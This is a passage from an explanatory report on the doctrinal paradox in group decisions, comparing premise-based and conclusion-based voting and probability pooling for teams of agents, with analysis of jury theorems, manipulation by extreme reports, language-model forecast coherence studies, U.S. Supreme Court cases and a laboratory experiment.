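Accepting a false conclusion may do more harm than rejecting a true one, as when a team approves faulty code. *The doctrinal paradox* compares the procedures with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which plots how often a rule accepts true conclusions against how often it accepts false ones. If the two errors count equally, premise-based voting scores better for every odd-sized group of three or more and every accuracy between one half and one.

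The proof compares how likely the two procedures are to disagree depending on which premises are true. In a committee of three members who are each right about a premise with probability 0.7, the probability that only premise-based voting accepts the conclusion is 0.13 if both premises are true and 0.056 if exactly one is. The ratio is 7 to 3, the same as a member's odds of being right about a premise. Switching to premise-based voting therefore adds more correct acceptances than false ones.

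This result differs from the tiny advantage of conclusion-based voting in the same committee because the mix of candidates is different. Giving equal weight to the two error rates assumes that deserving and undeserving candidates are equally common, and the analysis uses the undeserving candidates who are hardest to reject, those with one false premise. When each premise is true half of the time, undeserving candidates outnumber deserving ones by three to one. The paper acknowledges that its definition of the false-acceptance rate is somewhat arbitrary.

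Conclusion-based voting can be the better procedure when false acceptances count for more than missed ones. With three members, it is better exactly when a false acceptance is more than p/(1 − p) times as bad as a missed one, where p is a member's accuracy. This threshold is 2.3 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 9 at 0.9.

The paper also introduces a compromise called the path-by-path rule. The group accepts the conclusion if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first, and also outnumber those who reject the second. Suppose that three of seven members accept both premises, two accept only the teaching and two only the research. The three supporters outnumber the two who reject each premise, so this rule grants tenure, while conclusion-based voting denies it by four to three. With three or five members, the path-by-path rule is the same as conclusion-based voting. With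 eleven members and an accuracy of 0.75, the results are:

| Rule | Accepts if both premises are true | Accepts if exactly one is true | Best rule if a false acceptance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 0.93 | 0.033 | Less than about 7 times as bad as a missed one |
| Path-by-path | 0.78 | 0.011 | About 7 to 55 times as bad |
| Conclusion-based | 0.66 | 0.008 | More than about 55 times as bad |

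Members' accuracy matters more than how many members there are. Under premise-based voting, three members, each with accuracy 0.9, accept a deserving candidate 94 percent of the time and a candidate with a single weakness 3 percent of the time. With eleven members, each with accuracy 0.7, the rates are 85 and 7 percent.

Longer arguments strengthen the case for premise-based voting. In the earlier example of three agents who accept each of ten sound steps with probability 0.9, premise-based voting accepts the argument with probability 0.75 and conclusion-based voting with probability 0.28. If one step is bad and each agent spots it with probability 0.9, these probabilities fall to 0.02 and 0.004. If half of the arguments are sound, conclusion-based voting is the better choice only when accepting a bad argument is more than about 27 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If the bad step is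 subtle and each agent accepts it with probability 0.3, this threshold falls to less than four.

### A jury theorem for linked questions

Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to several linked questions, whose answers may be numbers. Their Theorem 4 assumes that members judge independently given the true answers, all have the same probabilities of giving each possible judgment, and are competent on every question in every situation. A competent member has a better than even chance of not underestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not overestimating it. For a yes-or-no question, this means a better than even chance of being right.

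By the theorem, the median answer to each question then never becomes less accurate as the group grows by two members at a time, and its accuracy approaches certainty. The medians also become consistent with one another, since the true answers are. For yes-or-no questions, the median is the majority answer, so the discursive dilemma disappears in large groups.

The tenure committee doesn't satisfy the third assumption, however. A member who is right about each premise 70 percent of the time is right about a deserving candidate's tenure only 49 percent of the time. The members are competent on the premises but not on the conclusion, so the theorem doesn't rule out contradictions for them.

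Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic". They can drop the requirement that members be alike, because it is enough for members to be competent on average. They worry more about the other two assumptions, that members err independently and that each has a better than even chance of being right. Members' errors may have common causes, such as discussion, shared evidence or shared working conditions. The evidence may also mislead everyone, in which case nobody has a better than even chance.

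Their Theorem 5 includes common causes in the description of the situation and lets competence vary with it. Members only need to tend to be competent, meaning that any level of accuracy above one half is at least as likely as the level equally far below it. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below certainty unless members are competent in every situation. Suppose that members are right with probability 0.8 on nine questions in ten, and with probability 0.2 on the tenth because the evidence misleads them. A single member is right 74 percent of the time, a majority of three 82 percent and a majority of eleven 89 percent, and no group can pass 90 percent.

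### Voters who want the right verdict

The calculations so far assume that members vote honestly. Members who want a particular verdict regardless of the truth have reasons to misreport their views on a premise, but members who all want the correct verdict can also have reasons to do so.

In the earlier committee of three, each member has accuracy 0.7 and each premise is true half of the time. Member 2 accepts the teaching and rejects the research, and the others vote honestly. Member 2's vote on the teaching changes the verdict only if the other two split on the teaching and both accept the research. Two members then accept each premise and one rejects it, so the candidate deserves tenure with probability 0.49. Member 2 should therefore vote no on the teaching despite accepting it. Honest voting is not an equilibrium here, even though all the members have the same aim.

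*Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2015) models a group whose members all want to choose the better of two outcomes. Which outcome is better depends on whether certain premises are true, and each member receives an imperfect private signal about the premises. For a group of any finite size, premise-based voting uses this information more efficiently than conclusion-based voting.

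Under premise-based voting, members can reproduce conclusion-based voting by voting yes on every premise or no on every premise, so their best joint strategy is at least as good as under conclusion-based voting. Because the members share an aim, none can improve on that strategy alone, so it is also an equilibrium. Bovens and Rabinowicz find conclusion-based voting more accurate in some cases, which is consistent with this result because their voters are honest. But a group that gains accuracy by voting strategically may record false reasons for its verdict.

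The same paper finds that the advantage is almost always small when many members hold independent opinions, because conclusion-based voting is then nearly efficient too. List's honest voters, however, reject a deserving candidate in that setting if their accuracy is 0.7, because only 49 percent of a large committee supports the candidate.

Strategic members can correct this. Suppose that members who accept exactly one premise vote for tenure 30 percent of the time. Support is then 62 percent for a candidate who is good at both, 38 percent for one who is good at one thing and 22 percent for one who is good at neither. The majority of a large committee is therefore right in all three cases. The members' best strategy does at least this well.

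Agents that follow an instruction to vote honestly won't do this, but a designer who knows their accuracy can get the same effect by lowering the quota. When agents vote honestly, a deserving candidate gets 49 percent support for tenure and any other candidate gets at most 21 percent, so a quota of 35 percent separates them in a large group. This works only if the designer's estimates of the agents' accuracy are good.

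In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) study which voting rules make full use of members' private information when all members want the group's judgments to be true. A quota rule, which accepts each proposition if its share of yes votes is high enough, does so in some cases but not all.

Separate quotas can fail in the committee of three if members care only about the verdict. With two yes votes on each premise, the candidate deserves tenure with probability 0.49, so the committee should deny it. With three yes votes on one premise and two on the other, the probability is 0.65, so the committee should grant it, whichever premise has the three. A quota of two on each premise wrongly grants tenure when both premises get two votes. Raising either quota to three wrongly denies it when that premise gets two votes and the other gets three. The best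 rule lets a unanimous vote on either premise make up for a two-to-one vote on the other.

### Errors that copies of one model share

When copies of one language model make the same mistakes, the paradox becomes rarer, but the team's accuracy changes too. Shared training and a shared prompt are common causes of the kind that Dietrich and List describe. Suppose that three copies with accuracy 0.7 give identical judgments on some share of two-premise questions and judge independently on the rest:

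| Share of questions with identical judgments | Both premises true: premise-based accepts | Both premises true: conclusion-based accepts | One premise false: premise-based accepts | One premise false: conclusion-based accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| All | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

As the copies become more alike, premise-based voting loses its advantage on sound arguments, and conclusion-based voting loses its advantage on flawed ones. When the copies always agree, both procedures give the same verdict as a single copy, so the designer gains nothing by running the other two.

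A shared blind spot harms accuracy more than occasional copying, because extra copies make the team more confident in the same mistake. Suppose that nine copies check a ten-step argument and each accepts a sound step with probability 0.9. One step contains an error that the model tends to miss, so each copy accepts it with probability 0.8. Premise-based voting accepts this argument 97 percent of the time and a fully sound one 99 percent of the time. Conclusion-based voting accepts the flawed argument 11 percent of the time and the sound one 17 percent of the time. It rejects the flawed argument far more often, but only because it rejects most arguments, sound or not, so its verdict gives little evidence either way.

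Better voting rules don't remove the problem. Lowering the quota on the conclusion helped the large committee because a deserving candidate had much more support than an undeserving one. Here the gap is small, since on average 35 percent of the copies would accept the sound argument and 31 percent the flawed one, so a lower quota would help much less. Strategic voting also depends on independence, because a member infers what the others know from the vote being close. If two of three copies always agree, the third never casts a deciding vote and has nothing to infer.

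In principle, a designer can still calculate how accurate each procedure is, but *The doctrinal paradox* explains that this requires the joint probability of every combination of votes, for true and for false premises. Knowing only that each copy is right 70 percent of the time isn't enough, because every row of the table above is compatible with that accuracy.

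## Pooling probabilities over premises or over conclusions

A yes vote on a step counts the same whether the agent is 55 or 99 percent sure of it. To take this confidence into account, a team can have each agent report a probability, and a program can then *pool* the reports, combining them into one probability for the team. Instead of choosing between voting on premises and voting on conclusions, the team then chooses whether to pool the probabilities of the premises or of the conclusions.

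Suppose that the three agents who checked the argument about the loop report how likely each step is to hold. Each agent treats the two steps as independent, so it multiplies its two figures to get the probability that the argument is sound:

| | Step one holds | Step two holds | Argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Agent 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
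| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Under *premise pooling*, the program averages the agents' probabilities for each step and multiplies the averages, which gives 0.40. Under *conclusion pooling*, it averages the agents' own probabilities for the whole argument, which gives 0.33.

Both results are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If each step has a probability of 0.63, the probability that both hold can be anything from 0.27 to 0.63, depending on how the steps are related. It is 0.40 if they are independent. A probability of 0.33 implies that if one step holds, the other is less likely to hold, although no agent believes this.

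Averaging creates the link between the steps. Suppose the team learns that step one holds. Agents 1 and 2 expected this and agent 3 did not, so updating the averaged probabilities weights the agents 9 to 9 to 1. Agent 2, who doubts step two, gains weight at the expense of agent 3, who accepts it, so the team's probability for step two falls from 0.63 to 0.52. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, defend this kind of shift with the example of two racegoers, one of whom was right about yesterday's race and so deserves more trust about today's. The defence is weaker for agents with different specialities, since being right about one step may be little evidence of being right about another.

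The difference between the two results is the covariance of the agents' probabilities for the two steps, which measures whether agents who rate one step highly also tend to rate the other highly. It is negative here because agents 2 and 3 doubt different steps. Conclusion pooling is not always the more cautious method. If the agents differed only in strictness and reported (0.9, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1), premise pooling would give 0.25 and conclusion pooling 0.36.

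### Linear and geometric pooling

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities for every proposition *A*:

*P*(*A*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*A*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*A*)

The weights are never negative and add up to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, present the theorem that characterises this rule, which they credit to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). It concerns problems with more than two *worlds*, or complete ways things could be. In the example there are four, one for each combination of good and bad steps. Linear rules are then the only ones that meet two conditions:

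- *Independence*, as for votes: the group's probability for a proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for it.
- *Unanimity preservation*: if all members have the same probabilities for everything, the group adopts them.

Each agent's weight must be the same for every proposition. If agent 1 alone set the probability of the whole argument and agent 3 alone set the probability of step one, the team would give the argument 0.81 and step one only 0.1, although the argument cannot be sound unless step one holds.

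As with votes, independence protects against agenda manipulation. The linear pool gives the argument a probability of 0.33 whether or not anyone asks about its steps, whereas 0.40 appears only if the program splits the argument into steps.

*Geometric pooling* works on worlds. For each world ω, it multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight:

*P*(ω) = *c* × *P*₁(ω)^*w*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(ω)^*w*ₙ

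The constant *c* makes the results add up to one. With equal weights, the three agents' pooled probabilities are 0.68 for each step and 0.46 for the argument.

Geometric rules preserve unanimity and satisfy *external Bayesianity*, meaning that the result is the same whether the members update on shared evidence before pooling or the group updates afterwards. Linear pooling is not externally Bayesian unless one member has all the weight. Some rules whose weights vary with the members' opinions also meet both conditions, and Dietrich and List find the extra conditions that would leave only geometric rules too technical to be compelling.

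In the example, geometric pooling also keeps the steps independent, since 0.68 squared is about 0.46. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, counted this as an advantage over linear pooling, but Elkin and Pettigrew's later survey finds that only a dictatorial geometric rule guarantees it. Independence is preserved here because each combination of truth values for the two steps is exactly one world. It can fail with a finer set of worlds, because the result of geometric pooling depends on how the possibilities are divided.

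Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. If we pool only their probabilities for rain and no rain, "no rain" stays at 0.50. If we pool all three outcomes, it rises to 0.51, because their disagreement about the kind of rain lowers the total for rain. The choice matters much more for the agents, since pooling only their figures for "sound" and "unsound" gives the argument a 0.26 probability of being sound instead of 0.46.

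The best rule also depends on where the agents' opinions come from. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when the members interpret the same information differently. When each member has separate information, they recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the probabilities without taking a root. Suppose every agent started from even odds on each step and then found its own evidence. On each step, one report of 0.9 cancels the report of 0.1 and the other leaves the probability at 0.9, so the argument gets 0.81. Copies of a model that have all read the same text share the same evidence, so multiplying their reports would count that evidence three times.

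### What the premise-based approach requires

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) extends the premise-based approach to probabilities. It requires independence only for premises, meaning that the group's probability for a premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise. Premises are usually basic claims such as "it will rain", not compounds such as "it will rain or be hot". No purely formal test separates the two, so Dietrich and List also allow a looser definition, on which a premise is any claim that should satisfy independence. A causal claim such as "carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming" can be a premise even though it links two other claims.

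Their main argument for the approach is that people usually work out the probability of a compound from its parts, and a group can do the same. They combine independence on the premises with one of three conditions about agreement. The table shows what follows for premises with no logical connection between them:

| If all members are certain of this, the group must be too | Two premises | Three or more premises |
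|---|---|---|
| Any claim at all | Same formula for both | Weighted average, with the same weights for every premise |
| That one premise implies another | Same formula for both | Same formula for all, not necessarily an average |
| A premise | Each premise can have its own formula | Each premise can have its own formula |

Short arguments explain the first row. Suppose every agent is certain that steps one and two are either both correct or both incorrect. The group must then be certain of this too, so it must give the two steps equal probabilities. By independence, the formula for each step uses only the agents' probabilities for that step. Each agent gives both steps the same probability, which could be any number, so the two formulas must be the same.

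Suppose every agent is certain that steps one and two never both hold, and that a third step holds exactly when one of them does. The group's probability for the third step must then equal the sum of its probabilities for the first two. A formula that always preserves sums in this way, and never gives a negative probability, is a weighted average.

The second condition also forces a weighted average if three of the premises can be jointly inconsistent although any two are compatible, as with the climate panel's propositions (*p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q*). Similar conditions force a dictatorship when the group votes yes or no on the premises, so reporting probabilities lets every member keep some influence.

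Premise pooling with multiplication violates the first two conditions. Suppose one agent is certain that only step one holds, and another is certain that only step two does. Both are certain that the argument is unsound, but their probabilities for each step average one half, and the program multiplies these averages to give the argument a probability of one quarter. With only two premises, majority voting cannot overrule a unanimous verdict in this way. Dietrich and List suggest that a group could also pool its members' estimates of how the premises are correlated, but that doesn't help here because neither agent reports any correlation. Averaging the agents' own probabilities for the whole argument solves the problem, but that is conclusion pooling.

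The third condition is the weakest, but it suits a team of specialists because it lets a program give a statistician more weight on the statistical step and a chemist more weight on the chemical one.

### Extreme reports

An agent can manipulate an average by exaggerating, and one that cares only about the verdict has a reason to report zero or one. This reference's arithmetic for the three agents gives:

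| | Premise pooling | Conclusion pooling |
|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Agent 1 reports zero on everything | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Agent 2 reports one on everything | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Under conclusion pooling with equal weights, one agent among *n* can move the result by at most 1/*n*. Premise pooling has no such limit, because the program multiplies the pooled probabilities of the steps, which compounds one agent's effect. Suppose ten agents check ten steps, and each gives every step a probability of 0.98. Both methods then give the argument 0.82. If one agent instead reports zero for every step, the result falls to 0.74 under conclusion pooling and 0.28 under premise pooling.

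Geometric pooling is even more vulnerable, because a single report of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the others report. Forbidding zeros doesn't help much. If agent 1 reports 0.001 for each step, the argument's pooled probability still falls from 0.46 to below 0.01.

Agents may also exaggerate when they all want the group to do well. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, analyse a group that invests its shared wealth according to the average of its members' reported probabilities. Each member wants the average to match their own belief. If one member believes an event has probability 0.6 and another believes it has probability 0.9, they report 0.2 and 1 in equilibrium, which average 0.6.

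Chambers and colleagues show that, with two possible outcomes and *n* members, the equilibrium average is the median of the members' true beliefs and *n* − 1 "phantom" beliefs at 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, (*n* − 1)/*n*. With three agents, the phantoms are 1/3 and 2/3, and the median for their beliefs about the whole argument is 1/3. The agents report 1, 0 and 0. The average has barely moved from 0.33, but the reports are now yes-or-no votes and no longer show how sure each agent is.

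### What medians protect and what they cost

Taking the median report limits the effect of an extreme one. Suppose five agents check ten steps, four of them give every step 0.95, and the fifth gives every step zero. The average for each step is 0.76, so premise pooling with the average gives the argument 0.06. The median is 0.95, which gives 0.60, the same as if the fifth agent had agreed with the others.

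This works because the honest agents agree. When they disagree, one report can move the median a long way. In the three-agent example, the median for each step is 0.9, so the argument gets 0.81. If agent 1 reports zero for both steps, each median drops to 0.1 and the argument gets 0.01, a much larger fall than under averaging. The median of the agents' conclusions stays at 0.09 in both cases.

As in the GDP example, separate medians can be incoherent. Here the medians are 0.9 for each step and 0.09 for the argument, but if each step has a probability of 0.9, both must hold with a probability of at least 0.8. A gambler could use a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, against a team that traded at these prices. If each bet pays 1 when its claim is true, the gambler sells the team a bet on each step for 0.9, buys a bet on the argument for 0.09, and makes at least 0.71 whichever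 steps hold.

*Truthful* rules, under which members do best by reporting honestly, can use medians and still produce figures with the right total. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies members who propose ways to divide a budget. Its rule adds phantom proposals for each item and raises them together until the medians add up to the whole budget. The same method can pool the probabilities of the four worlds, which also have a fixed total. With four phantoms at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*, it gives the argument a probability of 0.30, which drops to 0.09 if agent 1 claims to be certain that both steps fail. Members who want to minimize the total difference between the pooled figures and their own have no incentive to exaggerate under this rule, but a member who cares only about the verdict still does.

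### From a probability to a verdict

A team that must accept or reject an argument should accept it when the probability that it is sound is above *k*/(*k* + 1), where accepting an unsound argument is *k* times as bad as rejecting a sound one. This threshold is 0.5 if the errors are equally bad and 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as bad. The pooled probability may be far from the truth, and the rule can then lead to the wrong decision.

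The two methods disagree about the three agents' argument at any threshold between 0.33 and 0.40. At 0.5, both reject it. But if the program also applies the 0.5 threshold to the steps, it accepts both steps at 0.63 and rejects the argument, so the discursive dilemma returns even though the probabilities are coherent. A single agent can have the same problem, because two steps with probabilities of 0.7 each give the argument a probability of 0.49, which is below the threshold.

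The quota that keeps majority votes consistent also works as a threshold for accepting claims by their pooled probability, by essentially the same proof. For an argument with two steps, it must be above 2/3. The proof requires the pooled probabilities to be coherent, so it doesn't cover medians taken separately for each claim.

*Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) finds impossibility results even for rules that go straight from members' probabilities to yes-or-no group beliefs. One of these results applies to the same agendas as a known result about voting. The paper suggests premise-based rules as one option. Another is to pool first and then convert the pooled probabilities into beliefs. If a program applies a threshold of 0.5 to each step and derives the verdict from the results, it accepts the three agents' argument, even though premise pooling gives that argument a probability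 of only 0.40. Applying the threshold to the steps discards the information about confidence that was the reason for collecting probabilities.

The threshold also determines which agents can reverse the verdict. Under conclusion pooling with a threshold of 0.25, the team accepts the argument at 0.33. Agent 1 could reverse this by reporting zero, which lowers the average to 0.06. Agents 2 and 3 could lower it only to 0.30, because their reports are already close to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the team rejects the argument, and either agent 2 or agent 3 could get it accepted by reporting one. A program can check every agent this way by replacing its report with zero and then with one.

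### Language models' probabilities over linked claims

These methods mostly assume that each agent's probabilities are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this by asking language models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculating the largest profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical links. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. An agent's probability for a whole argument may therefore be inconsistent with its probabilities for the steps, and this could be worse in longer arguments.

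Pettigrew notes that linear pooling of incoherent members' probabilities usually gives an incoherent result, while geometric pooling always gives a coherent one. Some recent work avoids the issue by pooling answers to one question at a time. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), for example, combines several models' forecasts with linear pooling and with log-odds pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds and is closely related to geometric pooling. It learns the weights from past forecasts.

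Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied linked questions directly. They took forecasting questions, generated related ones, and had a system based on GPT-5.1 answer each separately. The related questions were opposites, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and chains in which each event implies the next, such as winning an election by 5 percent and by 1 percent. The authors measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Compared with a single run, the main methods changed the results as follows:

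| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums that must equal one | Violations of implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| A trained model that reads the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Averaging ten runs left about half of the inconsistencies, which suggests that many were not random errors that cancel out. Forcing the forecasts to be consistent removed all of the inconsistencies but improved accuracy less than averaging did. A smaller model that Yuan and colleagues trained to reconcile the forecasts was the most accurate. Without the reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent.

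The training penalised inconsistency, so the drop in violations is less surprising than the gain in accuracy. The study did not compare premise pooling with conclusion pooling, since its questions had no premises that jointly settled a conclusion. It suggests that a team should keep the agents' reasoning along with their numbers, because a program that pools only the numbers cannot identify which of two conflicting reports is based on a mistake.

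A program can detect some mistakes from the probabilities alone. An agent that gives each of two steps a probability of 0.9 must give the whole argument a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Before pooling, the program can ask the agent to reconsider any figure outside that range.

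## Court records and laboratory experiments with people

Appeals courts faced the paradox long before anyone had a theory of it, and their published opinions often show how each judge answered each question. For panels of judges, Kornhauser and Sager call premise-based voting *issue-by-issue* voting and conclusion-based voting *case-by-case* voting.

Courts generally vote case by case. *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Friedman and Weymark, 2021) explains that the nine justices vote on the outcome and hold no separate votes on the issues. One reason is that a court has to settle a dispute even if its judges can't agree on why one party should win. Friedman and Weymark quote the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook's remark that five justices can agree on a result more easily than on every proposition in a full opinion. Voting by case also means that a judge who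 thinks there was no contract doesn't have to say whether the defendant broke it.

According to the publisher's description of Hitt's book *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, a court that tries to resolve many disputes will sometimes give judgments without a consistent rationale, while one that insists on consistent reasons will leave many disputes unresolved.

### A case that followed the premises

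In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court's answers to the separate questions decided the case because one justice chose to follow them. Oreste Fulminante was in prison for another crime when a fellow inmate, secretly a paid FBI informant, offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about a rumour that he had killed a child. He confessed to murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter. An Arizona court admitted this confession and a later one as evidence and sentenced him to death. The Arizona Supreme Court then ordered a new trial without the first confession.

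The justices had to decide whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether the use of a coerced confession could ever be a *harmless error*, and whether it was harmless in this case. An error is harmless if the state can show beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the conviction. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and its use either could never be harmless or was not harmless in this case.

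| Justices | Coerced? | Can the error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own answers? | Actual vote on a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No answer | No | No |
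| Majority | Yes, 5 to 4 | Yes, 5 to 4 | No, 5 to 3 | No, 5 to 4 | Yes, 5 to 4 |

Only four justices had answers that called for a new trial. Scalia thought the informant had coerced the confession but that admitting it was harmless, and the other four thought Fulminante had confessed voluntarily. Yet one majority found coercion and another found that the error was not harmless, and those two findings together required a new trial.

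Kennedy wrote that his view on coercion "does not command a majority". To give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a death penalty case, he accepted the majority's view and voted for a new trial. If he had followed his own view, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four.

Other justices also reasoned from answers they rejected. White and three other justices thought that a coerced confession always requires a new trial. Under that view, whether the error in this case was harmless did not matter. They voted on that question anyway, and without their votes the justices would have found the error harmless by three to one.

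Members who care only about the verdict are predicted to misreport a premise when that gets them the verdict they want. Scalia wanted the conviction to stand, and his vote decided the question of coercion, so he could have saved the conviction by calling the confession voluntary, but he voted that it was coerced. This is weak evidence that justices are honest, because he may not have known what Kennedy would do, and because a ruling on coercion also guides later courts, which gave him a reason to care about it apart from the verdict.

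### Cases that followed the outcome

*National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949) went the other way. A company from the District of Columbia, which is not a state, wanted to sue a Virginia business in federal court. The Constitution allows such suits between citizens of different states. The company could proceed if the Constitution's wording already covered the District, or if Congress had the power to extend the right to its citizens. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, sets out the votes:

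| Justices | Constitution covers the District? | Congress can extend the right? | Suit can proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, Rutledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black, Jackson, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Douglas, Frankfurter, Vinson, Reed | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 7 to 2 | No, 6 to 3 | Yes, 5 to 4 |

The company won although a majority rejected each ground for its claim. Unlike Kennedy in a later case, no justice in the majority gave way on the outcome.

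The same thing can happen when a claim needs two premises. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers challenged government spending that they said supported religion. They relied on *Flast v. Cohen*, which had allowed a similar challenge. Seven of the nine justices accepted *Flast* as good law and six thought it applied, but only four held both views, so the taxpayers lost by five to four.

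The legal scholar David Cohen found 11 cases before 2010 in which majorities accepted a precedent and its relevance but the Court did not uphold it. Friedman and Weymark reviewed 19 decisions from 2010 to 2018 in which no opinion had a majority. They found one more possible example, depending on how one reads an opinion by Scalia.

### Counting the paradoxes

Hitt searched the Court's decisions from 1946 to 2010 more systematically. He selected cases that had no majority opinion and that involved several legal issues or an unusual coalition, one in which the winning justices were not all to the left or all to the right of the others on a scale of past voting. Law students read the opinions in each case and made a table like the one for *Tidewater*. They identified 146 paradoxes, about 2 percent of the roughly 7,400 precedents in his analysis.

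By comparison, if nine judges were each equally likely to accept or reject each of two premises, and judged them independently, the paradox would occur about 20 percent of the time. The Court's rate could be much lower because many cases depend on a single question, and because justices who exchange drafts and share legal philosophies don't judge independently.

The count also misses some cases. Hitt looked for judgments in which a majority rejected every rationale, which excludes *Fulminante*, where the majority's answers supported the result. A paradox can also go unrecorded when justices leave questions unanswered. Friedman and Weymark describe *Hoffman v. Connecticut* (1989), in which the record shows no paradox. The legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop argued that one would have appeared if Scalia had stated his likely view on an issue he did not address. They also suggested that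 judges may stay silent strategically to hide a paradox.

Minutes of private discussions can fill some of these gaps. France's Constitutional Council releases its minutes after 25 years, and Mongin and Ferey used them to study a 1985 decision on an education law. They suspect that the member who drafted the decision worded it to obscure a paradox.

Hitt found paradoxes in about 11 percent of decisions that exercised judicial review over Congress, but in only about 1.5 percent of the rest. The Court chooses most of its cases and tends to take hard ones, so these rates provide little evidence of how often the paradox occurs in an ordinary appeals court, let alone in a team of agents.

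### How later courts treat split reasons

Lower courts are supposed to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning, which is difficult if no reason has a majority. Hitt counted how often later courts expressly relied on each decision, adjusting for factors such as its age, its subject and whether it was unanimous. By this report's calculation from his estimates, the Supreme Court followed paradoxical decisions about 24 percent less often than others, appeals courts 29 percent less often and trial courts 46 percent less often. Yet the Supreme Court cited them more often, perhaps because the justices were trying to clarify or criticize them.

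Cases that divide the justices in this way may be harder to apply, regardless of how the justices voted on the reasons. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a working paper, reduces this problem by comparing different reasons within the same case. It uses cases in which a majority agreed on an intermediate reason for the result but split over why that reason was correct. It examines whether later judges treat the Court as a single agent with a coherent set of reasons. If they do, the paper argues, they should give equal authority to the majority's shared reason and to the premises behind it that only a minority accepted.

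To find such cases, the researchers checked Hitt's list and had OpenAI's o3 model search for others, then verified them by hand. Only five of the 16 cases they found were on Hitt's list, although most of the others fell within the years he had searched. One reason may be that the researchers also counted cases in which a justice was silent about a premise. Two recent cases lacked citation data, which left 14. GPT-5, another OpenAI model, then classified later courts' references to each reason as positive, negative or neutral.

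Later courts treated the majority's reason more favourably than the leading minority premise in nine cases and less favourably in three, with two ties. They treated it more favourably than the other minority premise in eleven cases and less favourably in two, with one tie. But they favoured it over both premises in only seven of the 14 cases, and the joint test was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

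The paper concludes that judges attribute the Court's decisions to its members and not to a mind of its own. The results fit this conclusion, but a 1977 ruling that Friedman and Weymark describe provides a simpler explanation. Under that ruling, when no opinion has a majority, the holding is the position of the justices who supported the result on the "narrowest grounds". Lower courts therefore have legal reasons to look for common ground among the justices, whatever they believe about group minds.

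### Which verdict people prefer

Court records can't show how the same people would decide if one feature of a case changed. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a hypothetical case in which seven administrators decide whether to move an employee to a new job that requires someone young and trilingual. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think both.

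Each participant read one of four versions of the story. The job was either one that everybody wanted or one that nobody did, and in half of the versions the second requirement was strong management experience, which is less common among young people. Participants then rated the two voting procedures on a five-point scale. The table shows how many clearly preferred premise-based voting, which gives the employee the job:

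| The job | Requirements | Preferred premise-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants it | Young and trilingual | 35% |
| Nobody wants it | Young and experienced | 42% |
| Everybody wants it | Young and trilingual | 50% |
| Everybody wants it | Young and experienced | 52% |

Participants were more willing to vote on the premises when this helped the employee, but the strongest predictor of their preferences was simplicity. People who found conclusion-based voting simpler tended to prefer it, and simplicity ratings explained about 16 percent of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5 percent for the desirability of the job. Bonnefon did not vary simplicity experimentally, however, so people may have called a procedure simple because they already liked it.

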